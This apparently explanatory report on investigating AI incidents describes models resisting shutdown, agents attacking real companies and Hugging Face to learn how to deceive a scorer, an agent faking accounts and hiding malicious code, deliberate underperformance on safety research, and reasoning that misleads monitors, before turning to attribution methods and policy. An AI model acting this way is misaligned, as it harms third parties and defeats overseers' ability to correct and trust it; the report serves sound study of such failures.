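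Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, Palisade warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the computer down. Some models disabled the script. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs, but in 7 of 100 when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign that the model had its own goal of self-preservation.

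Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran the test again. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it treated the maths problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. They then changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. The researchers concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more.

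Later that year, Palisade tried more models and more wordings. Some models still sabotaged the shutdown when explicitly told not to interfere, in one case in up to 97 percent of runs. The rate depended on how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's rerun is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused most of the resistance in the original test. It doesn't rule out an inclination to keep running, since a model with that inclination might still obey a clear order. In Palisade's later tests, models sometimes resisted despite a clear order, but they may still have been trying to finish the task. Repeating the test with the shutdown after the last problem would help, because the model would have no work left to finish.

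#### Anthropic's reruns

Anthropic used the same approach on its incidents. Its researchers restarted each model from a chosen point in the original transcript, edited the evidence it saw, and counted how often it still took the harmful step.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | It acted against the real company in 69% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
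| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a firm note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but took the harmful path about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
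| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | It stopped in 0% of reruns instead of 5.5% |
| Research model | Offered a way to give up without a penalty | It always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone |

A mistaken belief that it had permission best explains Opus 4.7's behaviour. Evidence that the company was off limits made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made none. But the model had done very little to check whether it had permission. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When they then asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

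Mythos 5's behavior doesn't fit the explanation Anthropic gave in July. If the model had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, making them look more real should have reduced the attacks. Instead, the model acknowledged more often that the systems might be real and kept attacking. Only telling it outright that they were real reduced the attacks, and even that didn't stop them completely. The model pursuing its task too far explains this better than an honest mistake does.

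The research model's results weaken the hopeful part of the July assessment. The model stopped by itself in the original run, but when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of cases. In the other replays, it might well have stopped a little later if each step gave it a fresh chance to, but it might have gone on indefinitely if its decisions were closely linked. An investigator with only the original transcript would have thought the model much more cautious than it was.

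How recently the model has read a rule also matters. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of reruns when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but in 40 percent when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. An operator can therefore truthfully say that it told the agent what was off limits, even though the instruction had lost much of its effect by the time the harm occurred.

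### Reading the reasoning and questioning the model

Investigators usually start with the chain of thought because it is the quickest to check. Taken alone, Mythos 5's reasoning supports the mistaken-belief explanation because it repeatedly described the model's surroundings as a simulation, even when security scanners began installing the model's package.

Anthropic tested this without asking the model about its beliefs. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1 percent during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about its situation kept it from doing so. For the research model, while it was debating the question, the figures were 66 and 31 percent.

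The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Just after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero. In between, it had gathered more evidence that the internet was real, which would be expected to make an honestly mistaken model acknowledge the possibility more often.

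Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers to ordinary questions, and in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it usually lowered its estimate, and it stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 percent of the time. Questioning an agent can still be worthwhile, but investigators should ask the same question in several ways and treat a change in the answer as a finding.

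Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's text called the environment simulated, the tools picked up a signal that it was real. These tools can make things up, and Anthropic regards the result as weak. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly lying in its reasoning.

Biased reasoning can mislead the people and programs that read it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. A sensible precaution is to have someone judge the actions before reading the agent's explanation of them. This doesn't always work, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model's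 reasoning hadn't mentioned the harm.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The first public explanation of the Hugging Face attack was that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. *Unprecedented* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a researcher who compared them to a student breaking into the teacher's house for the answer key.

The transcripts show why it was mostly wrong. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the correct flag for any task in ExploitGym, so most of them had little need for an answer key. Submitting the calculated flags would have been enough to pass, but the agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and wrongly expected a scorer to check how they obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could deceive it.

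In the analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had shown an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or records for about 30 percent. An AI model classified the motives, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check its work closely. They also found the two motives hard to separate, because an agent could want another agent's records to learn about the scorer. The figures are reliable enough to reject the answer key as the usual motive, but not to establish exactly how common each motive was.

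The correction affects how to respond to the incident. If the agents had wanted the answers, hiding them better would have been reasonable. But agents that want to deceive a scorer will try to interfere with whatever they think is judging them, including the records that investigators use.

A mistaken belief about permission can't explain this attack. The agents often noted that they were authorised only for their assigned target, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". Only three to six of about 1,300 transcripts showed an agent considering telling a human, and no agent told one.

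Some of the behaviour looks like a separate goal of helping other agents. In 21 of the 100 cases, the agents' reasons included helping the others, and some agents elsewhere in the records gave up their own chance of passing to run a risky experiment for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that. But the experiments were meant to help other agents pass the same test, and one OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had received some training in working together, which may have produced the habit of helping. A trained habit of gaming tests, combined with impossible tasks, fits the evidence best, but the investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

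#### The objection to the word "rogue"

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to describing the attack as the work of an AI acting on its own. He told O'Brien that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that this description takes some pressure off the company.

He is right about the safeguards. People at OpenAI also chose to launch tens of thousands of agents at once, gave some of them enough budget to run for days, and let a test continue in June after agents had scanned the company's network. None of these decisions required a model to misbehave, and a report on the agents' motives alone would omit them.

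Cools also said, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, that the system had followed the specific instructions in its prompt. The later investigation contradicts this, since the instructions permitted only one vulnerability per task. The agents took a step that nobody had asked for, under conditions that people had created. Calling the attack autonomous doesn't excuse OpenAI, because the term only describes where the step came from.

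### Looking for the cause in training

Investigators may know that a model tends to over-pursue its tasks without knowing where the tendency came from. To find out, they need the developer's training records, especially those from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for the results.

Anthropic searched these records for the biased reasoning seen in Mythos 5 and found milder forms in about 2 to 4 percent of training runs across several models. Most often, the model reasoned that it could break a rule because the automatic tests wouldn't check. The rate didn't rise during training, so the rewards had apparently not encouraged this reasoning directly. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training runs, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Some of those runs involved faulty tasks with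 no proper solution, similar to what happened in the incidents.

The resemblance is suggestive, but Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It found that adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. That result helps with fixing the problem, but it doesn't establish what caused it.

A developer can also test the suspected habit by training a model to have it. Anthropic had already trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to game its tests. It placed this version and eight ordinary models in a simplified copy of the situation that OpenAI's agents had faced. The altered version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, and the others never did. This shows that such a habit can be enough to produce such an attack. Only OpenAI can examine its own training to determine whether that happened in July.

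### Why the answer may stay uncertain

#### Chance

Gruber and Hilgert identify three reasons why an agent may behave differently under the same conditions. The model chooses its words partly at random, the text assembled for it varies slightly from run to run, and outside services may respond differently. Investigators can account for the model's randomness by running it many times, but they can't recreate the internet as it was on the night of the incident. In Anthropic's longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the responses from outside systems.

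Rerunning from the middle of a transcript may also make the model more likely to misbehave, because it starts with a record of its own earlier misbehaviour. Starting from the beginning avoids this, but the model may never reach the point where the harm occurred.

#### Reasoning that leaves out the real cause

Gruber and Hilgert also point to research, some of it by the providers, showing that models often fail to mention the clues that shaped their answers. And outsiders may see only a summary of the reasoning.

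In late July 2026, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried to get malicious code into a public software project. According to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the summer's incidents, the agent invented accounts to make its proposal look popular and wrote to real people to get them to run the code. After a reviewer challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access, so a containment failure does not explain the incident. But the institute had only the provider's summaries of the agent's reasoning, and it could not determine when, if ever, the agent had understood that the people were real. On Gruber and Hilgert's scale, the action may be clear enough, but the reason for it is indeterminate. The model was Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic plans to assess the transcripts itself.

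#### Models that suspect a test

A model may recognise that a rerun is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make a rerun misleading, because the model may behave better if it expects an examiner, or worse if it thinks nothing is real. When Anthropic built a simulated version of its hacking incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. In all of these runs, the models had correctly reasoned this time that their surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. Investigators can't easily remove this suspicion by making the simulation more convincing, because a perfectly convincing one would have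 to include real people and real systems.

### When an agent does less than people asked

An agent can also depart from its instructions by doing too little. Suppose engineers at an AI company notice that a model abandons working solutions when it helps with safety research, but reports that it has done its best. They could give it pairs of coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. If it regularly did worse when the purpose was safety research, a lack of ability would not explain the gap.

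Pursuing its task too far or habitually chasing high scores wouldn't explain the poor work either, because the model would be giving up on work it could do and lowering its score. The engineers would have to consider whether the model had a goal of its own, especially since it had hidden the poor work. If its reasoning expressed ethical doubts about the tasks, those doubts might be the cause, but something else about safety research could have produced both the doubts and the poor work. To test this, the engineers could rerun the tasks with details that remove the reason for doubt, or rerun them with a way for the model to refuse openly. If the model still did worse, they would have to look for another cause, probably in its training.

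## Weighing rival explanations and stating confidence

By the end of an investigation, the team may have an inconclusive fault test, a partial trail to an account, a few signs of a sponsor and an incomplete transcript. Someone then has to decide which explanation the evidence best supports, and how strongly. Most people pick the explanation that seems most likely and check whether the evidence fits it. It usually does, because most evidence fits several explanations.

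### Scoring the evidence against every explanation

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collected advice that he had written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. His best-known method, which he explains in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, has eight steps:

1. List every reasonable explanation, preferably with the help of people who think differently.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including anything that should be there but is missing.
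3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and fill it in one row at a time.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between the explanations.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove that explanation.
6. Check how the conclusion would change if the most important evidence were wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, including the losing ones.
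8. Name future discoveries that would change the conclusion.

The third step matters most. Heuer compares it to diagnosing a patient with a fever. A fever shows that the patient is ill, but so many illnesses cause fever that it hardly helps the doctor identify which one. Likewise, in the invented power outage, all five facts known on the first evening fit all four explanations, so they don't help investigators choose between them. A sixth fact that fit all four wouldn't help either.

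Suppose instead that an intruder breaks into a company that stores data for other firms. The servers hold card numbers, which a thief could sell, and the files of an AI benchmark, which few people outside AI development would want.

| Evidence | Misuse | State operation | Autonomous action | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder used a customer's valid password | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
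| Thousands of varied commands an hour | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits badly |
| Benchmark files copied, card numbers left alone | Fits badly | Fits badly | Fits | Fits badly |

Heuer would cross out the first row, then look for the explanation with the least evidence against it, which here is autonomous action. He looks at the evidence against each explanation because anyone can assemble a long list of evidence that fits a favourite. He also warns against dropping an explanation just because nothing supports it yet. Deception is the usual example. It leaves few signs when well planned, so analysts should keep it on the list until they have searched for it properly.

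There is little evidence that Heuer's method makes analysts more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, gave 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation a puzzle with a known answer. They had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to from 12 facts about him and the size of each tribe. Twenty-five of the analysts had taken a half-day course in the method and used it for the puzzle. Nine of them chose the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts whose answers the researchers could score.

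The training did change how the analysts worked. Twenty of the 25 trained analysts considered how well each fact distinguished the tribes, compared with eight of the 25 untrained ones. But only three trained analysts took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 untrained ones. Heuer's method gives no guidance on using this kind of information, called a base rate. In the table above, autonomous action ranks first whether such incidents are common or very rare.

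### The same intrusion with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule accounts for base rates by giving each explanation a prior, its probability before anyone looks at the evidence. Investigators multiply the prior by the likelihood of each clue, the chance of seeing that clue if the explanation is true. They then divide each product by the total for all four explanations, so the results add up to 100 percent.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation. Nobody has measured any of them.

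| | Misuse | State operation | Autonomous action | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of machine-speed activity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood of taking test material, not saleable data | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.00825 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |
| **Result** | 25.5% | 18.5% | 55.6% | 0.3% |
| **Result with priors of 0.595 for misuse and 0.005 for autonomous action** | 53.0% | 35.7% | 10.7% | 0.6% |

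With the first set of priors, the probability of autonomous action rises from 5 percent to about 56 percent. Most of the increase comes from the choice of files, since the first clue alone would have raised the probability to only about 12 percent.

In the last row, the evidence and likelihoods are the same, but the investigators consider autonomous intrusions ten times rarer to begin with. The probability of autonomous action is then only about 11 percent, and misuse becomes the leading explanation. Two competent teams could therefore agree on how to interpret every clue but name different culprits because they started with different assumptions about how rare such intrusions are.

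A prior should come from past cases, and here there are very few. Before July 2026, a prior of 0.005 for autonomous action would have seemed reasonable or even generous. It now looks too low, because several developers have since disclosed that their models broke into real systems during tests. Developers found those cases largely by searching their own records, and nobody knows how many others there are. Because the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, investigators should publish the prior they used and the value at which their conclusion would change. In this example, the probability of autonomous action passes 50 percent when its prior is about 0.04.

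Better evidence reduces the prior's influence. If the investigators found a third, independent clue that was ten times as likely under autonomous action as under any other explanation, the 56 percent would become 93 percent and the 11 percent would become 55 percent. More weak evidence may not help at all. *ARCANE* (2026) describes a simulation in which a Bayesian system tried to recognise returning attackers over 18 months. Its average confidence stayed at about 0.15 to 0.20, far below the 0.85 it needed for a high-confidence attribution, because the more sophisticated attackers looked too much alike.

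### What can spoil the calculation

**Clues that are not independent.** Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that each clue adds something new. Suppose the logs also show that the intruder never paused overnight, which is mostly another sign of the automation investigators already know about. If they count it as a separate clue with the same likelihoods as the machine-speed activity, the probability of autonomous action rises from 56 to 72 percent, although they have learned almost nothing.

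**Planted evidence.** Since the attack on Hugging Face, any intruder can make a break-in look like a runaway test by copying some benchmark files. If that possibility makes the theft of test material three times as likely under both misuse and a state operation, the probability of autonomous action falls to about 30 percent. The forged clues in the Olympic Destroyer malware also imitated what analysts were known to look for. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) proposes that AI agents collect evidence and suggest culprits, because a single attribution report now takes an analyst weeks. That could save a lot of time, but the agents would be working with the same planted evidence.

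**Explanations left off the list.** The calculation gives zero probability to anything the investigators didn't think of. Here, they could have missed an order given in good faith, such as a tester typing in the wrong company's address. The agent would work just as fast and look for the same files. If the investigators move 0.05 of prior probability from misuse to this explanation and give it the same likelihoods as autonomous action, the good-faith order and autonomous action each end up at about 36 percent.

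**Mixed causes.** The results can add up to 100 percent only if exactly one explanation is true, and often several are. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) criticises Heuer's method for making analysts judge unaided how explanations interact and when the evidence is good enough to commit to one. It proposes explicit rules for both, including rules for withholding a verdict. A simpler remedy is to treat each combination as a separate explanation, such as "a criminal's agent that exceeded its orders". Another is to do a separate calculation for each question on the ladder, such as whether a human asked for the harmful step and whether that person worked for a government.

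#### A real case with stated odds

In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking the programmer Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code for a widely used software library. Its anonymous operator later came forward and denied ordering the attack. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh lists the evidence for each explanation and gives his odds: 75 percent that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a human was posing as an AI.

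Shambaugh is more open about his reasoning than most victims, so others can check it. Much of his evidence for the first explanation fits the second equally well. The posts read like AI writing and appeared faster than a person could have researched them, but that would also be true if the operator had told the agent to write them. These clues count only against a human impostor. His evidence for separating the first two explanations is the agent's later apology, the absence of further attacks, and the word of an operator who, as he points out, has a reason to play down their own part. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* concludes from the available evidence that somebody directed the agent. Shambaugh's 75 percent is defensible, but it probably depends heavily on his prior.

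The case also has mixed causes. The file that defined the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down", and the operator didn't know when that line had appeared. If the operator wrote it, careless instructions partly caused the attack. If the agent added it while editing its own file, less of the attack traces back to a person. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

### Probability and confidence

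*ARCANE* uses "confidence" to mean probability, but intelligence agencies distinguish the two. A probability is a judgement about the world, such as how likely it is that a state ordered an attack. A confidence level describes how good the basis for that judgement is. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a 90 percent estimate that depends on one anonymous source.

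The American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) ties words for probability to ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

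On this scale, autonomous action in the invented intrusion is "likely" with one prior and "very unlikely" with the other. A report that used either term without mentioning the prior would mislead its readers. Under the directive, analysts should explain how a judgement depends on their assumptions and name signs that would change it.

It also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. "We have high confidence that a state was probably responsible" could mean that the evidence is strong, that the probability is high, or both.

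Confidence levels have no numerical scale like the one for probability. According to the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, the directive did not define the levels, so analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently. When Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, readers could not tell what standard the company had applied. A confidence level is useful only if it comes with the reasons for it, such as the number of independent sources and whether a suspect could have altered them.

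### How much proof each response needs

The same finding can be enough for one decision and far too weak for another, because the cost of a mistake differs.

| Response | What the person acting has to show | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting off an agent | Usually nothing to a court; a reasonable suspicion is enough under most service contracts | Lost work, or worse if the agent runs something essential |
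| Suing | That the claim is more likely true than not, in most American and English civil cases | Money and reputation |
| Prosecuting | Proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction | An innocent person's liberty |
| Retaliating against a state | No agreed standard, but international courts have demanded strong evidence for grave charges | Possibly a wider conflict |

An 11 percent chance that an agent is breaking into other companies is ample reason to stop it for a day. To win a lawsuit, a plaintiff must show a probability above 50 percent and identify a defendant. The 56 percent in the example is only the probability that some agent acted alone, and it doesn't identify the company that ran the agent. Courts are also wary of cases that depend mainly on a prior. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver said that a bus had forced her off the road, and only one company had a licence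 to run buses on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that this was not enough to find the company liable.

In a criminal case, a 56 percent estimate in favour of autonomous action would help the defence. Most serious computer crimes require intent, and a defendant could argue that nobody had asked the agent to do what it did. Prosecutors would need the agent's instructions or other proof of what the defendant intended.

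The rules for retaliation are the least settled. In 1988, the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms after a mine damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf. Fifteen years later, the International Court of Justice found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine suggestive but not conclusive, and it rejected the American claim of self-defence. A government that retaliates therefore risks a court later disagreeing with its analysts. Governments usually accuse someone on weaker evidence than the court required.

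### How people assign blame between humans and AI

Judges, ministers and the public also have intuitions about who caused an incident. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied these intuitions in five online experiments with British and American participants. In four of them, a widely used AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user. In the other, a human does the hacking. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the harm, how much it was to blame, and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also rated how likely the harm would have been without that party.

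The first study had 50 participants. The user in their story asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose the hacking itself. On average, participants rated the AI 80 as a cause and the user 42. The second study, with about 160 people, compared three versions:

| What happened in the story | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hacking (misuse) | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
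| The user wanted money; the AI chose to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People clearly distinguished an AI that followed a criminal order from one that chose to commit a crime. But they barely distinguished an AI that took a task too far from one that sought power for itself, although those two cases need different fixes.

The third study swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack banks, participants rated the human 92 as a cause and the AI about 25. They were thus much more lenient toward an AI that gave a vague order than toward a human who gave the same one. When the AI ordered the hacking outright and the human carried it out, they still rated the human higher as a cause.

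The last two studies are the most relevant to incident reports because they changed who was in the story. The fourth added the developer. When the developer had ignored a test showing that the AI could attack banks, participants considered the developer about as much of a cause as the malicious user. When the developer had skipped the tests altogether, they considered the developer about as much of a cause as the AI. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's. The fifth study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing.

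An investigator who describes the system in more detail than the people can shift blame without stating anything false. A report that names the model, the harness, the memory and three tools but refers to the people only as "the operator" may make the operator seem less responsible. It would be safer to describe human decisions in as much detail as technical components.

The experiments don't show how people reason when the facts are in doubt, because every story stated the AI's decision as fact. They also used only one invented crime. Carro and Lagnado review earlier studies, which had mixed results. In some studies of self-driving cars, people blamed the system more than the human, while in a study set in agriculture, they blamed a robot less than a person who had made the same decision.

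Professionals are also open to suggestion. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* describes an experiment by Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror, who gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same computer files from a supposed leak of confidential information. The files contained 11 relevant traces, and nobody found them all. Examiners whose background material suggested that the suspect was innocent found the fewest, and those who read about an ambiguous motive found the most. Examiners who heard that the suspect had confessed did about the same as those who had no background, so the effect isn't simply that suspicion makes people search harder. Even so, it would be sensible not to tell the people who read an agent's logs whom their colleagues suspect.

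### Who gains from which answer

The parties to an incident usually care which explanation is accepted. A victim would rather the culprit be a foreign state or an unprecedented AI than someone who guessed a password. Insurance can reverse that preference. After the NotPetya attack, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck because their policies excluded acts of war, and Merck had to go to court, where it won an appeal in 2023. The insurance market Lloyd's of London has since required many cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks.

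A developer generally does better if a user broke the rules than if its model did. If the model did act alone, the developer benefits if nobody could have predicted it. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that OpenAI called its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack "unexpected". The behaviour may well have surprised OpenAI's staff, but a negligence case would be about whether they could have foreseen it, and OpenAI had seen earlier warnings. Developers can also gain from the explanation that an AI acted on its own. Gizmodo advises readers to be suspicious of stories that make an AI sound uncannily independent, since a company such as Anthropic benefits from being seen as protecting humanity from its own product.

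Governments accused of an attack have a strong incentive to blame criminals or a runaway agent. The accusing government may prefer to blame a foreign culprit rather than a domestic company it has praised or failed to regulate, or it may blame criminals to avoid a confrontation.

Hiring outside experts doesn't remove these interests. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people trained in judging witness statements to assess a child abuse case, and told each one that their client was the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. Overall ratings of the witness's credibility did not differ significantly between these groups, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the witness than those working for the alleged victim's side. Half the participants used Heuer's method, and it made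 no significant difference. A forensic firm working for a hacked company or an AI developer is in a similar position, so its report should state who paid for it and who chose the questions.

Heuer's test for evidence also applies to statements by interested parties. In his example of whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing, he gave no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statements, because Saddam might have said the same thing whether or not he planned to retaliate. A government's denial that it ordered a blackout is equally weak evidence. OpenAI's admission in July 2026 was much better evidence, since a company has little reason to admit to an attack its models did not carry out.

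### A model finding

For the invented intrusion, a finding that follows these rules could read:

> An AI agent entered the company's servers with a customer's password and copied benchmark files, but not the card numbers stored beside them. The chance that it did so without a human asking is roughly even if such cases make up about 4 percent of comparable incidents, and much lower if they are far rarer. The main alternatives are criminal misuse and a state operation, and there is almost no chance that a software fault was the cause. The investigators have low confidence in these estimates because they depend on very few past cases and on two clues, one of which an intruder could easily have staged. A provider's transcript showing who set the agent's task would probably settle the matter.

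## What governments do while the cause is unknown or disputed

In the first week after an incident, investigators' best finding may be like the one above, with roughly even odds and low confidence. A government may have to act on it anyway. RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises in which officials and analysts practise acting on such findings.

### An attack with no known culprit

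*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours, with 11 to 14 players acting as the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president on national security.

In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack. Nobody controlled the agents or knew their goals, and they were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

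The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | Preferred response | What it would mean for relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China would be a welcome member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks before the agent spreads further | Rapid cooperation would be essential |

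The players considered these responses mutually exclusive. If the United States spent the first week mobilising against China, it could hardly expect China's help against the agents in the second. The players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive measures. In the second turn, their ideas for fighting the agents ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics.

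An exercise like this can reveal what officials would ask and which options they would lack, but it is poor evidence of what a real cabinet would do, because the players' decisions couldn't start a war or lose them an election. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and one run had no current or former senior officials. Smith and colleagues summarise notes of the discussions and don't say how many players favoured each response. The organisers also revealed the culprit after a week, so the exercise can't show how officials would cope if the uncertainty lasted years.

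RAND's later exercises suggest that identifying the culprit resolves less than the players hoped. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were attacking computer systems with FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government had funded. The officials knew what kind of culprit they faced but still debated whether the attacks were a national crisis. They had to rely on the developer's assessment of its own model, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

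A year earlier, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) had also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Viral Uplift exercise, which was run ten times with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help just as much after an attack as after an accident. Attribution mattered more in Robot Insurgency because the players were considering whom to strike.

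### How sure a government needs to be

A simple calculation shows how certain a government should be before it punishes a suspect. Let *p* be the probability that the suspect is guilty, *B* the benefit of punishing the right party and *H* the harm of punishing the wrong one. Punishment has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*, so it is worthwhile only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

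If the harm of acting on a wrong conclusion equals the benefit of acting on a right one, the government needs to be more than 50 percent sure. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it needs to be more than 90 percent sure. In the invented intrusion of the previous section, the probability of a state operation was 18.5 percent with one set of priors. Acting on that probability would be justified only if the benefit were at least 4.4 times the harm. That may be true of a diplomatic note asking for an explanation, but not of a military strike.

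A mistaken strike injures an innocent country, which may hit back, and leaves the real culprit free to attack again. In Robot Insurgency, a strike on China would also have deprived the United States of the partner it needed most. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that during the Solar Sunrise intrusions of 1998, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi when officials wrongly suspected Iraq.

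The formula compares punishing now with never punishing, but a government can also wait. Waiting usually improves the evidence, but it also reduces the benefit of punishing, because an ongoing attack continues and a late punishment deters less. France took ten years to accuse Russia of the attack on TV5Monde. Another weakness is that leaders choose the values of *H* and *B*. A leader who already dislikes a suspect can easily decide that a mistake would do little harm. This would be harder if officials had written down their estimates for different kinds of response before any incident.

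### Steps that don't need a culprit

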